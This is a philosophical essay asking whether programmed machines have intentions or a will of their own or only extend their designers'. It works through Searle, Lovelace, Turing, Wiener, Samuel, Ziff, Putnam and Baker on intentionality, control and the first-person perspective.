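# Are programmed machines extensions of their designers' will? Intrinsic intentionality and artificial minds

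## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether a computer could ever want, believe or mean anything, or whether such talk is really about the people who build and use it. People often conflate two arguments that a computer could not do these things. According to the origin argument, a machine's purposes still belong to its designers because they gave it those purposes. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) made the second, the syntax argument, famous. A program is a set of formal rules for handling symbols, and Searle held that such rules cannot produce meaning.

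Suppose a chess program follows the rule of thumb "never trade your queen for a pawn", an example from the philosopher John Haugeland's *Semantic engines* (1981). An opponent attacks the queen, the program moves it to safety, and a spectator remarks that the program wants to keep its queen. Whose want is this? The programmer is the obvious candidate because she wrote the rule, but she may never hear of this game, and if she is the opponent, she wants the queen off the board. The program's owner may want an entertaining evening and have no view about queens. Perhaps the program itself wants to keep the queen. Or perhaps nobody does, and the remark is only a handy way of predicting the next move.

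### Aboutness and intending

A want is always a want for something. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, or roughly "aboutness". Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, contrast a belief, which may be about icebergs, with an iceberg, which isn't about anything. What something is about need not exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond although there are none, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, counts the name "Zeus" as an example of intentionality because it at least purports to be about someone. Speaks also attributes intentionality to things outside the mind, such as the lines on a map, which are about streets, and the needle of a fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank.

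Intentionality is easily confused with intending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the idea is of a mind aimed at things as a bow is aimed at a target. An intention, in the ordinary sense, is a state of being set on doing something, and it guides action. It is one of many intentional states. A belief that it is raining is another, because it is about the weather, but having that belief is not being set on doing something. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) says intentionality has "only a peripheral connection" to intending.

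There are three separate questions about the chess program: whether any state inside it is about the queen, whether it intends to save the queen, and whether it has a will, meaning a capacity to form intentions of its own and act on them. A machine whose states were about nothing could not intend anything, because an intention is about what one is going to do. So if an argument shows that a machine's states are about nothing, it also shows that the machine has no will. But a machine might contain a record that really is about the queen's position and still not intend anything, so showing that its symbols mean something does not show that it wills anything.

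### Three sentences about thirst

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle uses three sentences to distinguish the cases. In the first, a man who has drunk nothing all day says he is thirsty. In the second, he says his lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. In the third, he says the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty".

If the man's remark about himself is true, he is in a state that involves a desire to drink, whatever anyone thinks of him. This is intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence is also literally about thirst, but only because speakers of French use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The lawn has no desire, and the speaker knows this and is using a figure of speech. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality at all. He says the same of the thermostat that "perceives" a change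 in temperature and the carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the mixture.

Searle means something more modest by "intrinsic" than the word suggests. He stipulates that it refers to real intentionality, as opposed to the mere appearance of intentionality or intentionality that comes from other people's uses. One of his examples is a strong desire for a cold beer. He also doesn't mean "not relational", the sense in which the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only relative to the earth.

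Searle argues by reductio that there must be a line between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a rule about how fast to get there. Anyone who rejects the distinction has to grant that the stone really wants this, and then everything in the universe has a mind. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but it shows only that a thirsty man differs from a stone. It does not settle which side of the line a chess program falls on, and Searle himself is unsure about fleas and grasshoppers.

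The chess program seems to fit both the derived and the as-if categories. The marks it prints for a knight's move are like the French sentence, in that they mean a knight's move because chess players read them that way. Its "wanting" to keep the queen looks more like the lawn. But when Dennett and Haugeland set out the common intuition about such machines, they describe the goal of winning as "artificial, derived", which puts the goal with the sentence. Neither classification gives the program a want of its own, but they differ on whether there is a want at all. If the want is derived, it exists and belongs to somebody else, whereas if it is as-if, there is no want to assign. The origin argument needs the want to be derived, because a machine with only as-if wants has no purposes that could have come from someone else.

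### Intrinsic and original

Haugeland uses a related pair of terms. On the view he describes, a computer's symbols have borrowed intentionality because, like smoke signals and writing, they mean something only because people have given them a meaning. Original intentionality belongs to whatever means something "in its own right". Speaks defines it as intentionality that cannot be explained in terms of other intentional phenomena.

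"Original" and "intrinsic" mark different contrasts, though treating them as synonyms does no harm when the examples are words on a page or a man's thirst. A state's aboutness is intrinsic if the state would still be about something when nobody interpreted it. The opposite is observer-relative aboutness, which exists only for those who interpret the thing in a certain way. A state's aboutness is original if it does not derive from the aboutness of something else.

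Suppose a father tells his daughter that Napoleon was exiled to Elba. She had never heard of Napoleon, and her new belief is about him only because her father's words were. Its content came to her from another mind. Yet the belief is hers. She may rely on it in a quiz or come to doubt it, and it remains a belief about Napoleon even if her father forgets the conversation and nobody ever guesses what she thinks. So here is a state with a passed-on content that needs no interpreter. (A strict reader of Speaks's definition might reply that, once she has the belief, facts about her explain what it is about, so that it counts as original after all. On that reading, too, its having come from her father does not make it any less her own.)

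If something has meaning only because people interpret it, it gets that meaning from them. The converse is false, because a thing can get its meaning from others and then no longer need them to keep it.

### Rules without meanings

The syntax argument requires some terms from logic and computing, and a very small program is enough to explain them:

1. Read the two letters on the slip.
2. If the left letter is Q and the right letter is P, write N.
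3. In every other case, write Y.

A clerk can carry this out without knowing what any letter stands for. The rules mention only the symbols' shapes and positions, which are a matter of syntax. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. Suppose Q stands for a queen one might give up, P for a pawn one would get for it, and N for a refusal. The clerk is then applying Haugeland's rule of thumb. Now suppose Q stands for a blast due at a quarry, P for the presence of people on the site, and N for an order not to fire. The rules are exactly the same, and nothing in them makes them about chess rather than quarrying. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, wrote a chess program in the 1940s for a human to execute by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the person following it need not know that the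 game is chess.

A computer program is a longer list of this kind, and a physical system that runs a program is said to implement it. Both a circuit and a clerk with a pencil can implement the three rules above.

Some interpretations of a set of marks are better than others. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of arithmetical marks that look like rubbish, such as "= 5 = 1 ÷". There are more than a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen marks among their usual meanings. Under one reassignment, the string means "nine divided by nine equals eight", and the machine's other strings are false too. Under another, it means "one plus one equals two", and all the other strings in his sample are also true. Such interpretations are rare, and Haugeland thinks they connect the marks with the numbers in a way that is no longer arbitrary. Logicians deliberately choose rules that never lead from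 true formulas to false ones, so a machine that follows them will produce truths even though it responds only to the shapes of the marks. But those formulas are true only under an interpretation, and Haugeland also holds that the marks themselves don't determine which one. A defender of the syntax argument will stress that somebody had to supply the interpretation, while an opponent will stress that it makes the strings come out true.

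### The two arguments

The origin argument can now go into steps.

1. Whatever goals and meanings a programmed machine seems to have, its designers caused it to have.
2. Goals and meanings that a designer caused a thing to have are derived from the designer's own.
3. What is derived is not intrinsic.
4. So a programmed machine has no goals or meanings of its own, and in acting it only extends its designers' will.

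Dennett and Haugeland describe a similar intuition, that sentences and diagrams are "prosthetic extensions of the minds of those who use them". On this view, a computer that answers questions from a stored encyclopedia is still a tool, and a computer given the more independent-looking goal of beating its owner at chess is still a toy. They say this intuition has persuaded many people that no artefact could have the sort of intentionality humans have, but that it "is not really an argument".

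Searle's argument runs differently. The version here follows a summary he wrote in 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

1. A program is purely formal: it consists of syntax.
2. Minds have contents: their states mean something.
3. Syntax is not by itself enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

Premise 3 carries the weight, and Searle supports it with the Chinese Room, his thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of them. (Searle later claimed that even a machine's syntax exists only relative to observers. The philosopher Ronald Endicott notes how much this differs from the earlier claim, which is only that syntax does not suffice for semantics.)

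The origin argument has a stronger conclusion than the syntax argument. If the origin argument is sound, a programmed machine has no purposes of its own. The syntax argument allows that a machine could have them for some reason other than its program. Searle accepts this possibility in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), where he holds that *only* a machine could think, since brains are machines, and that a man-made machine could think too but would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain.

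The origin argument and the syntax argument also don't depend on each other. Suppose a factory fault fills a memory chip with random bits that happen to form a working chess program, identical to one sold in shops. People designed the chip, but nobody gave it the goal of protecting a queen, so premise 1 of the origin argument is false of it. The syntax argument applies to it exactly as it applies to the program from the shop, because the rules are equally formal whether or not anyone wrote them.

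A biologist who wants her barn free of mice might build an animal for the purpose out of synthetic tissue. Haugeland mentions a similar case, an android that a chemical company might "brew and mold", and says it would probably not count as artificial intelligence, since nobody would have specified it as a computational structure. The syntax argument does not apply to the biologist's animal. Even someone who thinks that every brain runs a program of some kind can say that the animal's hunger comes from its tissue. But the origin argument applies in full, because a designer gave the animal its purpose. Reference works also separate the two objections. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* has one heading for free will and another for Searle on intentionality. The free will heading includes a query about whether this was the objection of Ada Lovelace, who wrote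 in the 1840s on the first design for a programmable computer.

The barn animal is also a problem for the origin argument. If it is built just like a cat, it is hard to believe that its hunger is really the biologist's. If the argument has a fault, it must lie in the move from "caused by a designer" to "derived" to "not intrinsic", and "derived" has two senses. In the strict sense, a thing has derived intentionality when it is about something only because people use or interpret it that way. Premise 3 is then true by definition, but premise 2 does not follow from anything said so far, since a designer can cause a state that does not go on depending on her interpretation. In a looser sense, "derived" covers any content that came from someone else. Premise 2 is then more plausible, but premise 3 is false, as the girl's belief about Napoleon shows. The argument sounds compelling when "derived"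 changes sense between the premises.

Someone who wants to rescue the argument has to explain what makes a designed machine like the French sentence and unlike the daughter. Haugeland doubts that this would be easy for every possible machine. He observes that a book pays no attention to what "it" says, which is one reason to credit the words to the author. A perfect robot would seem to act on its opinions, defend them when challenged and revise them when the evidence went against them, and he takes this to suggest that the opinions would be the robot's own. On Searle's classification, a robot that behaved this way could still have only as-if intentionality, like the lawn's thirst. Neither Haugeland's point nor Searle's depends on who built the robot.

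## Are a programmed machine's intentions only those of its programmer?

The early defenders of the origin argument rarely set it out in steps. They said that a machine originates nothing, that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, or that what it does depends on its maker's whim. Their critics often responded to a different claim, because the idea that a machine extends its designer's will can mean at least three things. It can mean that the designer can predict what the machine will do, or that she can control it by steering it, stopping it or changing its program. It can also mean that she is the source of its purposes, so that it pursues a goal because she wanted something to pursue it.

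Predicting what something does, controlling it, and being the source of its purpose are three different things. An astronomer can predict an eclipse but has no control over it. A man walking a strong dog has some control over where it goes, although he can't predict what it will try to chase. Suppose a shipowner leaves her fortune to a trust for the relief of sailors, and a century after her death the trustees are paying for eye surgery. She could not have predicted this and cannot control it, but she is still the source of the trust's purpose. Premise 1 of the origin argument, that designers cause whatever goals a machine seems to have, is about the source of those goals. Showing only that machines are unpredictable or hard to control therefore does not refute it.

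### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, but never built it. Ada Lovelace translated an Italian military engineer's article about the design into English and added her own commentary, *Notes by the Translator* (1843). In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warns against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thinks it can carry out an analysis but cannot anticipate analytical truths.

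Lovelace says that the engine can do anything we know how to order, which does not literally mean that it can do only that. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first quotes her words and then, some pages later, adds the "only" when he restates her objection as the claim that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. This stricter version is probably fair to her, since she contrasts taking orders with originating. But even the stricter version is not a claim that we can predict the machine's results, since people wanted engines to calculate for them because they did not already know the answers.

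Turing agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written that Lovelace's remark does not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn. On Hartree's view, the machines of her day simply did not seem to have that ability. Turing goes further. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, which means that with a suitable program it could mimic any machine that works in discrete steps. If some such machine can think for itself, the engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed. (Whether mimicking a thinker amounts to thinking is a question for the syntax argument.)

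Turing also answers two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine never does anything really new. He replies that nobody can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replies that machines often surprise him, usually because he has calculated in a hurry and assumed something false about a voltage. He attributes this second variant to a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once.

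Turing's reply about surprise defeats the prediction reading, but even a small program can be unpredictable. Elsewhere in the paper he describes one that he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. It answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies what it would do with a number they had not tried. It would be odd to credit this program with purposes of its own. Turing expects his critic to say that the surprise is due to some creative act by the person surprised, and he answers that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is a man or a book. That seems right, but the book is an awkward example for him, because readers who are surprised by a book still give the credit to its author.

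Turing's proposal for a learning machine is a stronger challenge to the idea that a machine's intentions are only its programmer's. He suggests writing a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hopes that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned and then try another, as in evolution but with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. Some of the teaching would work by reward and punishment. The designer builds the machine so that events just before a punishment signal become unlikely to happen again, and those just before a reward signal become more likely. Turing notes that this doesn't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox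 for the experiment to count as a success.

Rewards and punishments convey very little information, so Turing adds a language in which the teacher can give orders. Suppose the machine has stored "Everything that teacher says is true", and the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine can then derive the order as a well-established imperative, and its construction ensures that it starts the homework. Turing thinks the machine might also produce some imperatives itself by generalising from experience, such as never to use a slower method when another has proved quicker.

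Turing says the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, although he may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Understanding a machine's workings is therefore also different from predicting what it does. The homework is the teacher's idea, and the teacher need not be the designer. The rule about quicker methods may never have occurred to either of them, but it serves whatever task the teacher has set. The child machine would therefore have some means that nobody gave it, but Turing does not show that it would have any such ends.

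Turing compares minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile below a certain size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance grows. He suggests that most human minds are like the small pile, while a few respond to a single idea with a whole theory, and he asks whether a machine could do that. He admits that the comparison is not a convincing argument. It is still a good reminder that a human theorist's theory is her own even though she also starts from an idea someone else supplied.

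### Wiener on control

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. At first he did not think that machines had anything like a will. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, the American computer scientist Arthur Samuel (1981), who became Wiener's critic, quotes his 1952 opinion that the dangers of machines are not those of "an independent will" but of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form.

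By the end of the decade Wiener was more worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argues that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations (Wiener, 1960). He rejects the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and also the conclusion many people draw from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in whenever they like.

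Wiener's main example is a machine that plays checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the pieces it has won or lost and how freely its pieces can move, then plays the legal move with the highest total score. A learning machine also stops periodically to review past games, works out which weights would have fitted best with winning, and continues with those weights. Wiener reports that after ten to twenty hours such a machine was markedly better than the person who had programmed it, though still clumsy in the endgame. He concludes that these machines "most definitely escape" from the fully effective control of their makers. He says they show originality in their tactics and even in their weights, although the list of factors they can weigh may be rigid.

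This argument is too quick, because Samuel, who programmed the checkers machine at IBM, could still switch it off or rewrite it after it beat him. Wiener's argument about speed is better. He grants that people may be able to understand any machine sooner or later. But a machine can work so much faster than its makers that they understand what it did only after it has finished, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it. Designers who don't know the "tactical intentions" of a machine's operations don't know when to intervene, so an off switch is little use to them. The control reading therefore fails for any machine that works too fast for its makers to follow.

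The source reading does not fail with it. Wiener assumes the source reading in most of his examples. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner with bottles he cannot sell. A machine that has learned from a war game wins on points, but the nation does not survive. In the story of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for the death of his son. In each case, somebody supplied a goal that was not quite the one he had in mind. Wiener advises us to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want, which makes sense only if people put it there.

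Wiener also compares machines to slaves. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener holds that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated duller Roman masters. But a slave has wishes of his own before anyone enslaves him, and he uses his intelligence to pursue them. To apply this to machines, Wiener would have to show that they acquire wishes of their own as they become more intelligent. Samuel's checkers machine does not show this, since it only gets better at the one thing Samuel wanted it to do.

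### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied to Wiener's article in *Science* in September 1960, four months after it appeared there. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. He argues that the intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He also held that a gap remains between carrying out human wishes and having a will.

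Samuel's claim is about where a program's intentions come from. He can hardly have meant that programmers always know what their programs will do, since his own program had beaten him, and his remark about subsidiary intentions lets him accept Wiener's facts. Suppose that after a night of learning, the program gives mobility more weight than Samuel would have, and so passes up a capture. Samuel did not intend this move and may not understand it. But he did tell the program to win, and he wrote the procedure it uses to adjust its weights. Its apparent intention to keep its pieces mobile follows from that instruction, that procedure and the games it has played. Neither Turing's surprises nor Wiener's worries about speed refute this claim.

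It is much less clear that the derived intention is Samuel's. An editor asks a reporter to find out why a bridge has closed, and the reporter decides to interview the engineer. She forms this intention because of what the editor wants, using methods he taught her, but it is still her intention. The editor may not know that the engineer exists. So an intention can be subsidiary to another person's, and derived from it by that person's rules, without belonging to that person.

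Samuel would no doubt answer that the reporter has a will and the machine does not, which is plausible for a checkers program. But this answer uses the machine's lack of a will to show that its intentions are not its own, so he cannot also use the fact that its intentions are derived to show that it lacks a will. He might do better to say that the machine has only as-if intentions, as his quotation marks around "intentions" suggest. But then, as with the lawn's thirst, there would be no actual intention that could belong to the programmer.

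### Magic or illusion?

Samuel ends by saying that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or believe that man's will is an illusion and man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's. His reasoning seems to be that a machine works mechanically, so if it had a will, that will would have to be either something beyond the mechanism, which would be magic, or just mechanism. On this reasoning, if a will can be just mechanism, then people may be mechanisms too, and what they call their will is an illusion.

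A naturalist about the will, meaning someone who thinks that human willing is part of nature, would reject the last step. Physiologists explain digestion by chemistry, but nobody concludes that digestion is an illusion. If a will is a capacity to form intentions of one's own and act on them, then a woman who decides to emigrate and books her passage is exercising hers, even though her brain obeys physical laws when she decides. So the naturalist can say that human actions are mechanical, in the sense that physical processes produce them, and that the human will is real.

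Samuel's choice looks more forced than it is because "mechanical" also means "by rote". Answering a different objection, Turing distinguishes rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts, such as "stop if you see red lights", that a person can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Turing accepts that if a complete set of laws of behaviour regulates a person's life, that person is some sort of machine. But such a person need not be following rules of conduct, let alone rules that somebody else wrote. The naturalist claims only that people may be subject to laws of behaviour.

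Some philosophers will side with Samuel. They think that a real will has to be the ultimate origin of its choices, and that nothing wholly subject to physical laws could be that. For them the choice Samuel offers is fair, but it then counts against a will in people as much as in machines. To deny a will to machines and keep one for people, he has to show that human action is not mechanical, which he simply assumes in offering the choice.

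The naturalist has removed one reason for thinking that no machine could have a will, but she has not shown that any machine has one. She can agree with Samuel about checkers programs. Samuel could also give up the point about mechanism and argue from origin instead. He could say that even if a human brain is a mechanism, nobody specified it to carry out their wishes.

### Ziff's whim and Smart's objection

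The American philosopher Paul Ziff argued in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959) that robots cannot have feelings. One of his arguments is about language. Only living creatures can literally have feelings, he says, and robots are not living creatures, so it is contradictory to say that a robot feels tired. Another is a form of the origin argument. He says that what a robot does will depend on "the whim of the man who makes it" (quoted in Long 2010, *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, a later defence of Ziff's conclusion). We could build one that acts tired after lifting a feather, or that cries out in pain at a gentle caress. Ziff infers that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them.

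The feather example does show that tired behaviour alone is poor evidence that a robot is tired, if its maker can attach that behaviour to any event she likes. The same goes for an actor who groans on cue. But the actor still has a psychology, even if it isn't the one his groans suggest, so the unreliability of the behaviour as evidence does not settle what is going on inside.

Ziff's further claim, that the only psychological truths are about the makers, is much harder to defend. Suppose Samuel's program has come to overvalue mobility. Samuel himself had no preference for mobility. He wanted the program to improve, but he would have wanted that whatever weights it settled on, so his wish cannot explain why it settled on these. The explanation lies in the program and the games it has played. Even if a fact about the program's weights is not a psychological fact, it is still not a fact about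 Samuel's mind.

A maker's whim also concerns only what she could have done when she built the robot. It does not let her foresee what a learning robot will do, or stop it once it is out of reach. She is still the source of the robot's dispositions, but Ziff gives us no reason to infer from this that whatever those dispositions amount to must be hers.

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued against Ziff's thesis within months in *Professor Ziff on robots*, a two-page note in *Analysis*, the journal that had published Ziff's paper. Smart was known for the view that sensations are brain processes. Anyone who holds that view can say that whether a subject is in pain depends on what is happening in the subject, not on who arranged for it to happen. The maker would still be the source of a robot's states, but truths about those states would not therefore be truths about her. This would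 not by itself make robots any more likely to feel, since a robot might have nothing that counts as a brain process. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, notes that Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technology, which means that better robots will not settle the dispute.

### Putnam on records and reprogramming

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagines a robot called Oscar, who obeys the same psychological laws as human beings. Oscar need not behave like any particular human being, since two people may obey the same psychological laws and still behave differently, even after similar childhoods. Putnam asks whether Oscar is conscious, using the word broadly to cover thoughts, attitudes and character traits as well as feelings.

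According to what Putnam calls the phonograph-record argument, a robot plays behaviour only as a record plays music, so when we laugh at a robot's joke, we are really enjoying its programmer's wit. Putnam agrees that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were just a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. Such a robot, unlike Oscar, could not learn anything its programmer didn't know. Oscar's builder gives him psychological laws, but she can't predict how he will behave in real life, any more than a psychologist who knew all the laws of human psychology could predict what her neighbours would do. If Oscar begins as helpless as a baby, grows up among people and eventually invents a joke, the programmer has invented "a system which could one day produce new jokes", not the joke itself.

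Like Turing's reply, this one defeats the prediction reading, but it also bears on the question of source. A comedian's record reproduces wit the comedian already had, whereas Oscar's joke had no earlier wit to copy, and his programmer may have no sense of humour. The reply works less well for basic wants, because one could grant that the joke is Oscar's and still say that he enjoys making people laugh only because his programmer built him that way.

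The reprogramming argument belongs with the control reading. According to this argument, a robot has no real character of its own because someone could at any time reprogram it to behave in the opposite way, and a human being reprogrammed like this would be a monster and no longer fully human. Putnam imagines a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen without destroying his capacity to learn and to change, perhaps even back into a criminal. The surgeon has not created a monster. Because the robot Oscar has the same psychology as we do, people can reprogram him only as far as they can reprogram a human being. If the surgeon's power over the criminal does not show that the criminal had no character, a programmer's power over Oscar does not show that Oscar has none.

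Putnam's answer to a related objection can also be used against Ziff's feather example. The philosopher Kurt Baier had argued that some experiences are painful in themselves, whereas engineers could easily reprogram a robot to treat as painful a jangle it had treated as pleasant. Putnam replies that this depends on what realises the pleasure. If it is something peripheral, surgeons could in principle make the same change in a human brain. If it is a highly structured state of the whole brain, the change may be impossible in humans and robots alike. A maker could, on a whim, fit a robot with a device that makes it groan when it lifts a feather, but it is doubtful that she could do so and still leave it with a human psychology, in which tiredness comes from effort, makes further effort unwelcome and goes away with rest.

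These replies work only if Oscar has a human psychology. Rogers Albritton, who commented on Putnam's paper, objected that the idea of such a robot presupposes a good deal about human beings that is doubtful, and thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". The phonograph-record argument is true of a talking doll, and nothing Putnam says about Oscar shows otherwise.

His most general objection, which does not depend on Oscar, is that the arguments against robots rely on two facts: robots are artefacts, and they are deterministic systems whose behaviour someone has selected in advance. He argues that it is only contingently true that human beings are not like this. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated our every utterance, the arguments, if sound, would imply that we are not conscious. They also fail to show that no robot is conscious, since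 the behaviour of a robot that learns need not be preselected.

Putnam grants that the creators can predict us and are the source of our purposes. We could add that they can rewrite us whenever they please. A follower of Samuel might say that our purposes would then have been the creators' all along. But a woman with toothache who reads about the discovery in the newspaper still wants to see a dentist. The creators may have caused this want, and may even have planned it, but they have no toothache and no wish to see a dentist themselves. So someone can cause a want in another person, and fully predict and control that person, without having the want themselves. This doesn't show that any robot wants anything, but if a robot doesn't, the reason must be something other than its having a maker.

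Putnam also reports an argument that Ziff made in conversation, though he adds that Ziff may not accept it in that form. If something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but is full of gears and miniature furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism, not a plant. On this argument, structure rather than behaviour determines whether something is alive, and only living things are conscious. Putnam replies by imagining two artefacts with the same psychology and purpose, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. He cannot believe that the meaning of the word "alive" obliges us to call the soft one conscious and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam stipulates that the designer has programmed both to the same extent, so even if the soft one has a mind and the hard one does not, programming cannot explain the difference.

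Putnam rejects the arguments against Oscar's being conscious, but he finds that the arguments for it fail too. He imagines robots who build robots of their own and wonder whether these are conscious. The builders already know all the physical and psychological facts about the new robots, and he sees no reason to think they are missing some further fact. They have to decide whether to treat the new robots as fellow members of their linguistic community. He thinks we are in the same position with Oscar, so the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Until we decide, it is neither true nor false that Oscar is conscious. Putnam would rather count Oscar as conscious, because discriminating against a body for its hardness seems to him as silly as discriminating against people for the colour of their skin.

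If this is right, Samuel and Ziff were wrong to treat the absence of a mind as a plain fact about every possible robot. But the view is harder to accept for intentions than for sensations. Suppose Oscar runs for a bus because of an internal state that represents the departure time, and that state would have let him walk if the bus had been due later. Whether the state guided him does not seem to be up to us. Putnam could agree and say that we have to decide only whether to call the state an intention.

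## Can a computer act on intentions of its own?

Oscar runs for his bus because a state inside him represents its departure time. Guiding his behaviour may not be enough to make that state an intention. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981) argues that anyone who intends to do something must be able to think of herself as "I", and that no computer can do this.

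1. Only something that can form intentions is an agent.
2. Only something with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
3. No machine has such a perspective.
4. So no machine is an agent.

This argument differs from both the origin argument and the syntax argument. None of its premises mentions a designer, and Baker grants for the sake of argument that a computer has thoughts in the weak sense of internal states with content. If she is right, no such states could amount to an intention, however rich their content.

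Baker regards premise 1 as true by definition, since by an agent she means a being that can form intentions. An agent need not put them into words, and someone can intend to reach a lecture on time without ever telling herself so. Baker takes her model of intending from the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda. On his view, to intend to do something is to be disposed to think a thought such as "I shall do A" and to endorse it in thinking it. The endorsement matters because the same words can express a mere prediction. A man who says "I shall fall asleep in this lecture" may be predicting from experience, without intending to fall asleep. Castañeda calls the thoughts involved in intending "practitions", to distinguish them from propositions, and holds that they have a causal thrust that predictions lack.

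### The missing millionaire

On this model, every intention contains an "I". Baker uses a story to show what is special about it. Kidnappers seize J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He recovers but can't remember his earlier life, and he scrapes a living on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing J. Johnson in the newspapers, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but he does not believe that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, and at about the same time he reads that mismanagement has ruined J. Johnson's financial empire. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is a pauper.

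J. Johnson can have either belief without the other, so they are different beliefs, even though both are about the same man. Baker thinks similar cases can be constructed for any name or description. Oedipus, for example, orders a search for the killer of Laius. The description fits him, but he is not thinking of himself as "I" when he uses it. The first-person perspective is irreducible in the sense that replacing "I" with a name or description may change the thought. Baker says her view is compatible with theories on which self-consciousness arises out of life in a group, and she does not infer that the self is private.

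An addition to the story shows why this might matter for intending. Suppose that, before the collapse, the newspaper reports that J. Johnson can save his company by signing a document in New York by Friday. The farmer hopes that J. Johnson will sign it, but he won't pack a bag until he realises that he is J. Johnson. Baker makes the same point about a man called Jones, who intends to go home. Jones has to think of the person going home as himself, and it isn't enough that this person is in fact Jones.

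Some intentions seem to be about other people. Jake may intend for Dan to go home. Baker suggests that this is partly a prescription, and that as far as it is an intention, Jake intends to do something himself, such as telling Dan to go. She adds that intentions also presuppose first-person beliefs. Woodrow Wilson could not have intended to make the world safe for democracy unless he believed that he himself was in a position to influence other nations. Nor could he have believed that the outcome was already fixed whatever he intended. (Determinism might still be true. Baker's point is only that he could not have thought of his own future as closed in that respect.)

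### From facts about oneself to "I"

Premise 3 is the controversial one. A computer can print "I am in state S", where "I" refers to the computer, but a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me" also refers to itself in this sense. Baker declines to offer a test that a machine would have to pass. If the test used only third-person terms, we could never know that passing it was sufficient, because the case of J. Johnson shows that third-person facts do not settle first-person ones. If it used terms like "he himself", it would presuppose what it was meant to test.

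Instead she argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective. A program is a set of instructions, so it would need rules for turning separate items of data into first-person thoughts. Baker doubts that suitable data exist, because she accepts the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that facts get their relevance from situations which no set of explicit rules can capture. More importantly, she claims that there are no rules for turning data into first-person thoughts. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he didn't conclude that he was the killer. People connect facts to themselves in such varied circumstances that Baker thinks it futile to look for rules governing how they do it, and they rely on first-person beliefs they already have. If no rule takes even self-conscious people from third-person facts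 to "I", she argues, then no rule could produce the capacity to think "I".

Baker is right that no list of third-person facts entails a conclusion about oneself. But this is also true of people, who do have a first-person perspective. Baker says they cannot have got it by inference, so they must have got it some other way, perhaps through the growth of a nervous system. To exclude machines, she would have to show that a machine could get one only by inference from stored facts. The word "rule" makes this look easier than it is, because a program's rules determine what the machine does at each step, but the steps need not be inferences from facts about the machine.

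Her other argument concerns mistakes about who "I" refers to. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be wrong about the heartburn, which could be a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose it is. Baker then imagines a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q keeps the two apart when a question calls for a third-person answer, but systematically answers as if it were R when a question calls for a first-person answer. Smith could never make this mistake, so Baker concludes that for a computer "I" works as just another name.

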